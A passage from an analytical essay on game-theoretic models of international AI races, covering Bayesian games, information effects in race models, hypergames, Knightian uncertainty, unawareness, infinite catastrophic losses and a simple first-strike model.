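| 10% | 97% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 45% | 50% |

The first group always races, so no state can be more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will pause. That isn't enough for the second group, so it races too. The chance of a pause is now at most 85 per cent, so the third group races. That lowers the chance to at most 70 per cent, so the fourth group races. The chance is then at most 45 per cent, which is too low even for the last group. Everyone races, although 95 per cent of types would prefer a mutual pause.

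If the fourth group needed 65 per cent instead of 75, the chain would stop before reaching it, and the last two groups could pause in equilibrium. An analyst would therefore need to know how nervous the moderately nervous governments are, as well as how likely a reckless one is.

### What the lottery requires

The analyst first needs a list of types. Harsanyi argued that a player's uncertainty about its rival's options can be treated as uncertainty about the rival's payoffs. The analyst lists every strategy that any player thinks the rival might have, and gives the rival an extremely low payoff for using any strategy it lacks. A state that suspects its rival has a secret sabotage unit can therefore treat "has the unit" and "lacks the unit" as two types. This method works for options that some player suspects, but not for outcomes that no player has thought of.

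A model must also assign probabilities to the types, and most models take these from a common prior. Players have a common prior if they would all assign the same probabilities given the same information, so they disagree only when their information differs. Harsanyi called games with a common prior "consistent". *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) shows that the prior of a consistent game is essentially unique, and recommends trying a consistent model first unless there is a special reason not to.

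A race between hostile governments may supply such a reason. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge among them. The governments in Tan's model that each think their own AI is safer than the rival's could have a common prior if they keep their estimates secret, because each may have seen different test results. But they don't have a common prior if they still disagree after openly stating their estimates and each believes the other is sincere. An analyst can still define a game in which each state has its own prior, but must then justify two sets of probabilities.

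It is also unclear where the probabilities would come from. An insurer can study thousands of customers, but there is no similar record of superpowers in China's position that would show how many turned out to be reckless. Harsanyi's device is therefore a reply to the second premise of the argument about ill-defined games, but not to the third. In the example with A and B, reasonable estimates of p could fall on either side of 1/2, and A's best choice depends on which side p is on.

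### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Even in a fully specified game, the players may not hold the beliefs that an equilibrium requires. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition.

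Rivals rarely know each other's choices in advance, so the main results concern conjectures, which are the probabilities a player assigns to the others' possible choices. To "know" something here means to assign it probability 1.

| | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | Each knows both players' payoffs | Each knows everyone's payoffs |
| **Rationality** | Each knows that both are rational | Each knows that all are rational |
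| **Conjectures** | Each knows the other's conjecture | The conjectures are common knowledge |
| **Common prior** | Not needed | Needed |

The proof for two players is short. Suppose B thinks there is some chance that A will race, and B knows that A is rational, what A's payoffs are and what A expects B to do. Then racing must be a best response to what A expects, because otherwise B would have ruled it out. The same reasoning applies to A's conjecture about B, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

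The equilibrium is in the states' conjectures about each other, so the actions they take may not form one. In the stag hunt, each state could think the other equally likely to pause or race. Both would then be indifferent between the two, so one might pause while the other raced, which is not an equilibrium of the table.

With three players, two may agree about what the third will do and the result may still not be an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players play matching pennies while a third either takes a payoff of 2 or bets that the coins will match, which yields 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show either side, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player declines it. But if the third player thinks the coins will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 and the third player takes it. Everyone's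 conjectures, payoffs and rationality can be common knowledge in this example, and the result is still not an equilibrium because the players have no common prior.

Two secretive governments would struggle to meet even the two-player conditions. A may not know whether B fears catastrophe, which is part of B's payoffs. A would also have to know how likely B's leaders think it is that A will race. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know a salesman's conjecture by knowing the salesman's customer statistics. A government has no such statistics to consult. It might steal its rival's intelligence assessment, but it could hardly be certain that the rival's leaders believed it.

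Aumann and Brandenburger found that equilibrium reasoning about two players doesn't require common knowledge, in which each knows what the other knows, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Critics sometimes say that it does, and both Aumann and Brandenburger had earlier written something similar. Common knowledge is needed only when there is a third player, such as another state or an AI company that makes its own decisions.

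These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. A state with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what its rival is thinking, so secrecy is a problem for equilibrium reasoning mainly in the stag hunt and chicken.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

One might expect a race to become safer as the rivals learn more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that the opposite can happen. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each team has or chooses the following:

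- Its capability is a number drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Its safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team chooses this itself.
- Its enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much it minds another team's success.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 in a disaster. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability matter more than reducing safety.

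Armstrong and colleagues solve this game under three assumptions about what the teams know. With two teams, the results are as follows.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won already, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

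When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they would seldom win even if they were careful, so they have little to lose.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team's safety level is now its lead divided by e, again capped at 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the weaker team would do better by overtaking.

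The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 50% |
| **Their own capability** | 33% | 78% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. Learning about the rival raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from winners with low capability, which requires both teams to be weak. When each team also knows its rival's capability, the danger comes from teams being close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

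Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent when μ is 6. Five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so the winner is less likely to be weak.

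### Adding luck

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the outcome. Two states again choose between safety and performance, but a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter, m, called decisiveness. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

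Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. Whether it helps to know the rival's capability too depends on m. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the race is more dangerous with private capabilities when m is below 6, and with public capabilities when m is above 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched states gain less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that don't know how closely matched they are adjust more slowly.

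In the model by Roussel and colleagues, decisiveness, m, is the inverse of σ. The values of σ compared earlier, 0.1 and 0.2, give an m of 10 and 5, which lie on either side of this line. So the uncertainty about how research effort turns into victory, which determined whether the game was a stag hunt or a harmony game, would also determine whether two states should reveal their progress.

The size of the effect also varies. At these values of μ and enmity, the formulas by Armstrong and colleagues give a chance of disaster in a fully decisive race of about 49.5 per cent, whether states know only their own capabilities or each other's as well. The chance falls to 20 per cent if states don't know even their own. In this example, nearly all the added risk comes from states knowing their own capabilities, and no treaty could remove that knowledge.

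Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally and neither state knows its own capability or the other's, the states in a fully decisive race choose a safety level of 0.44 instead of 0.8, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent. Safety falls because the total weight is fixed, so giving the loser half of it makes a state's own precautions count for less if it wins. In the earlier examples, pausing could become dominant because a second racer brought extra danger.

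### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. The United States learned that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead when it launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then gave priority to its own delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite about four months later. This fits the prediction that states race hardest when they can see that the race is close.

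The race to build intercontinental missiles is an example of private information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40.

This case fits the model less well. Players in the model are unsure of their rival's capability but know the true odds, whereas American officials were mistaken about the odds. Most of the American build-up, from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, also came after officials knew the truth, so ignorance of Soviet capabilities cannot explain that part.

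### Is ambiguity the main danger?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes a more favourable view of openness in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and red lines. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race that everyone could observe might therefore be safer than a slower, secret one. Once AGI existed, it could also help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

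Kreps is mainly concerned with war by miscalculation, while the two formal models deal with accidents caused by haste. More openness could reduce the risk of miscalculation but increase the risk of accidents. Even for accidents, the models partly support Kreps. In them, public information is safer than private information when luck plays a large enough part, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

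Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test despite worries that it might ignite the atmosphere. A fast, visible race between two closely matched states may therefore combine high decisiveness with public information, the conditions under which the model predicts that openness does harm.

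Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the problem. AI companies had sometimes held back a new model for months, but by 2025 they were allowing outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, which leaves less time for the long ambiguity Kreps feared.

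Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which governments can see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power in use. But Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may fall behind, and describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Any argument that openness calms the race would then also have to explain why states would choose to be open.

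### When each side sees a different game

In a Bayesian game with a common prior, states may be unsure about each other, but they agree on what the possibilities are and how likely each one was at the start. In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed hypergames for conflicts without that agreement. A hypergame is a set of games, each describing the situation as one player sees it. The players may disagree about the payoffs, the available actions or even who is playing. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979), an early application, used a hypergame to study decisions in oil shipping.

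Suppose that both A and B really have stag hunt payoffs, but each is convinced that the other is reckless and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A sees this game:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In A's table, racing is dominant for B, so A expects B to race, and A's best response is to race too. B's table has the roles reversed, so B reasons the same way. Both race and get 2 each. If each had known the other's payoffs and trusted the other to pause, both would have paused and got 4 each.

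Neither state learns anything from this, because its rival does exactly what it expected. *Hypergames 101*, a LessWrong post, calls such outcomes "hypergame-preserving", as opposed to "hypergame-destroying" outcomes, which surprise at least one player and expose the misunderstanding. If A's spies reported that B was cautious, A would still expect B to race, because B would still think A was reckless. For both to stop expecting a race, B would also have to learn the truth about A, and each would have to know that the other had learned it.

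One can rewrite this hypergame as a Bayesian game in which each state is cautious but assigns probability 1 to its rival being reckless. These beliefs cannot come from a common prior that gives any probability to both states being cautious, because such a prior would leave a cautious A with some doubt that B is reckless. An analyst using Harsanyi's device here must therefore know what each government wrongly believes, as well as what both really want.

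Mistaken beliefs can also lead both states to pause. Suppose both have the chicken payoffs used earlier, in which mutual racing is the worst outcome, but each again thinks the other will race whatever happens. Each pauses, expecting a payoff of 2, and gets 3 because the other pauses too. Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium of the actual game, so an analyst who knew both states' payoffs but not their beliefs would not have predicted it. Better intelligence might end the mutual pause, since a state that learned its rival was about to pause would do better to race.

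## Outcomes with no known probability or no finite cost

A state with false beliefs about its rival can still have a complete payoff table, even if the table is wrong. But an analyst may be unable to complete the table when one possible outcome is an AI catastrophe. There may be no good grounds for giving the catastrophe a probability, or it may be so bad that no finite payoff seems low enough, or both.

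### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Economists often call the second kind Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describes the standard illustration, which Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. An urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If they also prefer red to white, no probabilities can explain their choices, because black and white together make up two thirds of the balls and so can't both be less likely than red.

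Experts can estimate the chance of losing control of a new kind of AI, but nobody has a record of similar systems from which to calculate it. Although Tan's formulas contain a single probability, π, that an AGI system is safe, Tan's case for deterring uncertified deployment appeals to Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities are unknown. Under that uncertainty, the leader "cannot reliably discount the existential tail risk".

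Leonard Savage's 1954 theory seems to make the distinction unnecessary. Savage proved that people whose choices are consistent in certain ways act as if they had a probability for every event, including events with no objective odds, such as horse races. A government whose policies were consistent in these ways would then act as if it had a probability of catastrophe, even if it never wrote one down.

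But Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a small world. Binmore's earlier paper *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them.

On Binmore's reading, Savage's decision-makers start with gut feelings. They ask what they would believe after every possible course of events, then revise their answers until they are consistent. This process produces the probabilities, and it requires a full list of what might happen. The resulting probabilities may still be inaccurate, just as a gambler who feels lucky can bet consistently and be wrong about the roulette wheel.

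Binmore does not object to using Savage's theory within game theory, because a game lists all its players, actions and outcomes and so is a small world "almost by definition". The actual contest between two governments may not be a small world, so anyone who models it as a game has to argue that the list leaves out nothing important. Savage gave little help with that argument. Binmore noted in a 2016 paper that Savage never made clear how complex or surprising a world must be to count as large.

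*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a can manufacturer, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with the designer of an aircraft's flight control system, who can't make a similar claim. The aircraft's operating conditions are too complex and uncertain, and there may be no optimal design. If a state likewise has no best response to its rival, there is no equilibrium to calculate.

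### Assuming the worst probability

A player who cannot settle on one probability may still be able to name a range. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this case called maxmin expected utility. As *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) describes it, the player finds the lowest expected payoff of each action across the range of probabilities, then chooses the action for which this lowest payoff is highest.

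Suppose that AI built in a race is either controllable or uncontrollable, and nobody knows which. State A's payoffs are:

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 3 | 3 |
| **A races alone** | 4 | −6 |
| **Both race** | 2 | −6 |
| **A pauses alone** | 1 | −6 |

B's payoffs mirror these. Both governments accept that the chance of uncontrollable AI is somewhere between 1 and 15 per cent, which gives these expected payoffs:

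| | 1% | 8% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A races alone** | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| **A pauses alone** | 0.93 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

The same evidence can lead to either of two games, depending on how the governments treat it. If both use the midpoint, 8 per cent, racing alone is worth more than mutual pausing and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both assume the worst, racing alone is worth only 2.5, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium and they are in a stag hunt.

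Mutual racing is an equilibrium under either rule, and would remain one even if the governments learned whether the AI was controllable. A state that switched to pausing alone would get 1 instead of 2 in one case, and in the other it would get −6 whether it paused or raced. Game theorists call this an ex-post equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium however the unknowns turn out. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* describes the concept as very conservative, and many games have no such equilibrium. Where one exists, an analyst can identify it without any probabilities.

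Assuming the worst can lead a state to race rather than hold back. In Tan's race to deploy AGI first, suppose that deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each state 100, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A state thinks its own system has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being safe, but it knows less about its rival's system and puts that chance at 20 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints the two systems are equally safe, and the state prefers to lead only if the prize is worth more than 2. If it assumes the worst of both systems, letting its rival deploy is worth −80, while deploying first is worth −61 even if the prize is worth nothing. The state therefore hurries to deploy first only because it knows less about its rival's engineering than about its own, and its rival can reason in the same way.

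A game can have an equilibrium even when the probabilities are unknown. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) proves that an equilibrium exists in any game where players are unsure of each other's types and assume the worst, provided they may randomise. But the analyst has to know both the range of probabilities and the rule the players use to make decisions. Binmore prefers to average the upper and lower probabilities. With equal weights, this gives 8 per cent in the example above, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

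Experiments do not settle which rule to use. Many have found that people avoid ambiguous bets, but Binmore and two colleagues found very little such aversion when they presented Ellsberg's problem as a small world. Suspicion seems to matter, since asking subjects in one experiment whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to ambiguity. If governments behave similarly, they would be most inclined to assume the worst about things their rivals control, and in Tan's race, assuming the worst speeds up deployment.

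### Moves that a player has not thought of

Using a range of probabilities does not help a player with an event they have not considered. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) studies games in which players may not know every available move. The work is partly motivated by war, where having a technology that the enemy is unaware of can be critical.

In the simplest example, A moves first and can end the game, which gives each player 1. If A continues, B chooses between two moves. The first gives A 0 and B 2, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. If A knows about both moves, it can predict that B will choose the second, so it continues. If A has never thought of the second move, it expects to get 0 by continuing, so it ends the game. In that case, the usual equilibrium analysis gets A's choice wrong, even though the analyst has described the actual game correctly.

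Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for every game it might believe it is playing. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, as they call it, each of these strategies is a best response within the game the player believes in. They prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. To do so, they treat the same player as a separate player for each game it might believe in, then join all the games into one larger game that ordinary methods can handle.

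The result holds only if the modeller knows every move, including those the players have missed. A historian may know them all, but someone forecasting an AI race does not. For moves that a player suspects but can't describe, Halpern and Rêgo add a "virtual" move to the game as that player sees it. The player estimates what would follow, much as a chess program scores a position without playing the game to its end. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a side may become more willing to make peace overtures if it suspects its enemy has some unknown technology.

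It is less clear that the result should be called an equilibrium. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, gives the example of an employer who delegates a task to an agent but knows of only two of the agent's three possible actions. The agent takes the third, which gives the agent 10 and the employer nothing. Both chose rationally given what they knew, but the employer now knows about the third action and would not delegate again. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because playing them changes how the players see them. The employer has discovered a new possibility, rather than ruling out known ones as in ordinary learning.

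Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use a weaker concept, rationalizability, which requires each player to make a best response to some reasonable belief about what rational opponents will do, even if that belief is wrong. The two approaches may differ little, because Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, found that generalized Nash equilibrium is closely related to rationalizability in simple games where every player is aware of everything.

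Schipper also showed that if players of a finite game keep playing rationalizable strategies and updating their understanding of the game, they can reach a version in which nobody discovers anything more, and that version has a true equilibrium. This result answers the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who complained in 1972 that game theory leaves no room for surprise, the most powerful element in the art of war. But it depends on playing again. A state that learns of a new weapon by being disarmed with it may not get another round, unlike an employer who signs one bad contract.

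### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. These weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

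This kind of discovery was foreseeable. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and both already planned to adopt the newer standards. A planner could have included "someone breaks part of today's cryptography" as a virtual move. Suppose switching standards early means a loss of 1, and suffering a break before switching means a loss of 20. Switching early is then worthwhile if the chance of a break in the meantime is above 5 per cent. The planner can make this comparison without knowing which algorithm will fail or why.

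Other decisions depend on the particular weakness, which nobody could have listed in advance. Whether a state would exploit it against a rival depends on what the weakness lets the state read or forge, what resources each attack takes, and whether the victim would notice. Two teams found the weaknesses separately, so a state that kept such a discovery secret could not assume that no one else had made it. Governments that have seen only the public statement now know that a move exists but not what it is, which is the situation Halpern and Rêgo describe.

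Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The planner in the example above would do the same after raising the estimated chance of an early break, without adding a new outcome to the table. An entry as vague as "some unknown attack" can cover almost any surprise, but it is hard to assign a probability to a category that broad.

Binmore proposes a way to reason after such a surprise. Suppose a government had put the chance that a rival would read its secret messages within five years at 10 per cent, without considering that the encryption might be broken mathematically. It now has to judge how much of that 10 per cent to assign to a mathematical break. Its old beliefs support only a range of 0 to 10 per cent, and whether it should assume the worst again depends on the rule it follows.

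### An infinite loss

Human extinction raises a different problem, because some people consider it worse than any finite loss. That view conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms about consistent preferences from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the use of expected payoffs. As Stefánsson states the axiom in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the decision-maker is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

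Let A be winning an AI race, B a mutual pause and C extinction. Continuity then implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to be worth accepting for a chance of victory instead of a pause. People accept similar gambles with their own lives. Stefánsson mentions someone who crosses back over a road to pick up a dropped £5 note, at a slight risk of being killed by a car, but adds that people taking such risks doesn't prove it would be irrational to refuse them.

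If extinction is worth minus infinity, no such probability exists, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the expected payoff minus infinity. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if both states race, 10 per cent if one does, and one in a billion if both pause. Every cell of the table then contains the same payoff for both states:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |
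| **A races** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |

Neither state can gain by switching, so all four cells are Nash equilibria, and there is no basis for preferring a one-in-a-billion risk to a 20 per cent one. If a mutual pause carried no risk, its payoff would be finite and neither state would abandon it. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, because a state that paused alone would also face minus infinity. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, racing against a racing rival was better than pausing by 1.6 for any finite cost of catastrophe, but an infinite cost removes that difference.

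Models of AI races usually assume continuity without naming it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models victory and catastrophe as all-or-nothing events. The paper notes that, because its model uses expected values, some single probability of a very good or catastrophic outcome would give the same conclusions as a more complicated mixture of outcomes. That would not be true if some outcomes were infinitely bad. The model also treats decisive defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI, though the paper acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting. If extinction were infinitely bad, treating defeat as no better would make defeat infinitely bad too, and a state that feared both would have no way to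 choose between them.

### Restoring a ranking

The simplest solution is to give extinction a very large but finite cost, as in Roussel and colleagues' model and the other race models. The payoffs are then ordinary numbers, so Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium, but the number chosen determines which game the states are playing.

Another solution is to assume that payoffs have a floor, so that making an enormous disaster even worse lowers the payoff only slightly. Nash's theorem applies here too, but a floor can lead to strange choices. Suppose extinction has the floor payoff of −100, a war that kills most of humanity has a payoff of −95, and peace has a payoff of 0. A state would then prefer a 94 per cent chance of extinction and a 6 per cent chance of peace to the certainty of that war.

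A lexicographic ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A state with this ranking compares the chances of extinction first, and considers ordinary payoffs only if those chances are equal. Stefánsson gives the related example of philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule violates continuity because no prize can compensate for even the slightest increase in that danger.

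Lahiri (2026), in *Pair-valued bi-matrix games and lexicographic equilibrium strategy profiles*, gives a test for equilibrium in such games. The strategies must form an equilibrium when only the more important payoffs count, and no player may have another action that ties on those payoffs and does better on the less important ones. In an AI race, the result depends, as it did with finite costs, on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If one racer creates a 10 per cent chance of extinction and two create a 15 per cent chance, pausing is dominant however much a state wants to win, and the game is a harmony game. If two racers create no more danger than one, a state whose rival races faces the same chance of extinction whether it races or pauses. Ordinary payoffs then decide, so a state that wants to win races too, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

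Some lexicographic games have no equilibrium, even if players may randomise. Fishburn proved this in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* with a game that fits the earlier example of a cyberattacker with two possible targets and a defender who can guard only one. In this version, one target is a critical system, the other is a minor one, and both sides consider the minor one only to break ties.

1. If there is any chance that the critical system is unguarded, the attacker always strikes it.
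2. If there is any chance of a strike on the critical system, the defender always guards it.
3. If the defender always guards the critical system, the attacker always strikes the minor one.
4. If the attacker always strikes the minor system, the defender guards that instead, which leaves the critical system open.

No pair of strategies ends this cycle, but an equilibrium does exist when the payoffs are finite. If the critical system is worth 1,000 times as much as the minor one, then in equilibrium the attacker strikes the critical system with probability 1/1,001 and the defender leaves it unguarded with the same probability. As the ratio grows, both probabilities approach zero, but the cycle would restart if they reached it.

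*Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) traces the failure to a conflict between the levels of the ranking. Each level, taken alone, is a game with its own equilibria, and these may not coincide. Fishburn's proof contradicted what game theorists, including Fishburn, had commonly assumed, and led to the conclusion that "game theory without the Archimedean axiom is rather barren". (The Archimedean axiom is another name for continuity.) This is too pessimistic about the AI race above, which does have lexicographic equilibria. But anyone who uses such a ranking has to check each game, because Nash's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

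Some number systems also have infinite quantities of different sizes, so that a 20 per cent chance of an infinite loss is worse than a 10 per cent chance. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses one of these, the hyperreal numbers, to compare gambles that the standard approach treats as equal. Such comparisons require either giving up ordinary continuity or allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) allows infinitesimal probabilities, using a related number system, and proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In the cyberattack game, if the critical system were worth infinitely more than the other, there could then be an equilibrium in which the attacker strikes it with infinitesimal probability, though no government could carry out that strategy with real dice.

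Those who treat extinction as a special case also have to say how bad an outcome must be to get the same treatment. Stefánsson imagines outcomes ranked from best to worst in small steps. Suppose a state will accept some chance of a slightly worse outcome in return for a slightly better one. Suppose it will also always accept a gamble whose bad outcome is one step worse if the chance of that outcome becomes small enough. Repeating this eventually leads to a gamble with some chance of extinction that the state considers as good as safety. To avoid this, the state must refuse the trade at some step. Stefánsson shows that a threshold for catastrophe can block the argument, but a government would have to decide whether a war that killed a tenth of humanity fell above or below it.

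### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 10 per cent, a loss of 100 has 1 per cent, a loss of 1,000 has 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in the loss, the total would be about 1.1. Distributions in which the probability of extreme events falls slowly are called fat-tailed.

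Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself produces fat tails, because people have too little experience of extreme events to rule out very large damage or to know how quickly its probability falls as the damage grows. He combined this with the standard assumption that extra income is worth more to people the poorer they are. As outcomes worsen and people are left with almost nothing, the value of a little more income grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of setting aside one more unit for the future is infinite. This result became known as the dismal theorem, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then justify almost unlimited spending on prevention.

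Weitzman illustrated the problem with 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. After allowing for the further greenhouse gases that warming soils release, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 per cent and above 20°C at 1 per cent, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". To get a finite answer, he added a parameter for how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation's extinction. The conclusions depend heavily on this parameter, whose value the model does not determine.

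Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* sorts the criticisms into three kinds. Some critics say the theorem is irrelevant to choosing a climate policy, some doubt that the tails are fat, and others reject the theorem's assumption about how people value consumption near zero. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem leads to unacceptable conclusions. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that it implies the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, which nobody proposes to do.

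The same difficulty could arise in an AI race. The cost of catastrophe in the RAND model can stand for a probability multiplied by a loss, and this cost is finite only if the worst losses become unlikely fast enough or the loss has a limit. Past accidents with weaker systems are poor evidence for either condition. An analyst can put a limit on the loss, but if the tail is fat, the cost depends mainly on where that limit is. With the probabilities in the first example, counting only losses up to 1,000 gives an expected cost of 3, and counting those up to a billion gives 9. If the game changed between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt at an expected cost of 5, the choice of limit would determine which game the two states were in.

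## Threats, first strikes and the doomsday machine

The race models discussed so far either leave out deliberate attacks or include them in the loss from a catastrophe. But an attack, unlike an accident, happens only if a government orders it, so a model of misuse has to include that decision.

### Building and attacking

A simple version has two stages. State A first decides whether to build a powerful AI system. If it does, it then decides whether to use the system for a disarming strike on B's nuclear forces or to refrain. The strike succeeds with probability s. Success is worth G to A, and failure brings retaliation that costs A an amount L. If refraining is worth 0, the strike pays when sG is greater than (1 − s)L, which means that

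s > L / (L + G).

| Loss from retaliation | The strike pays if s is above |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |
| 999 times the gain | 99.9% |

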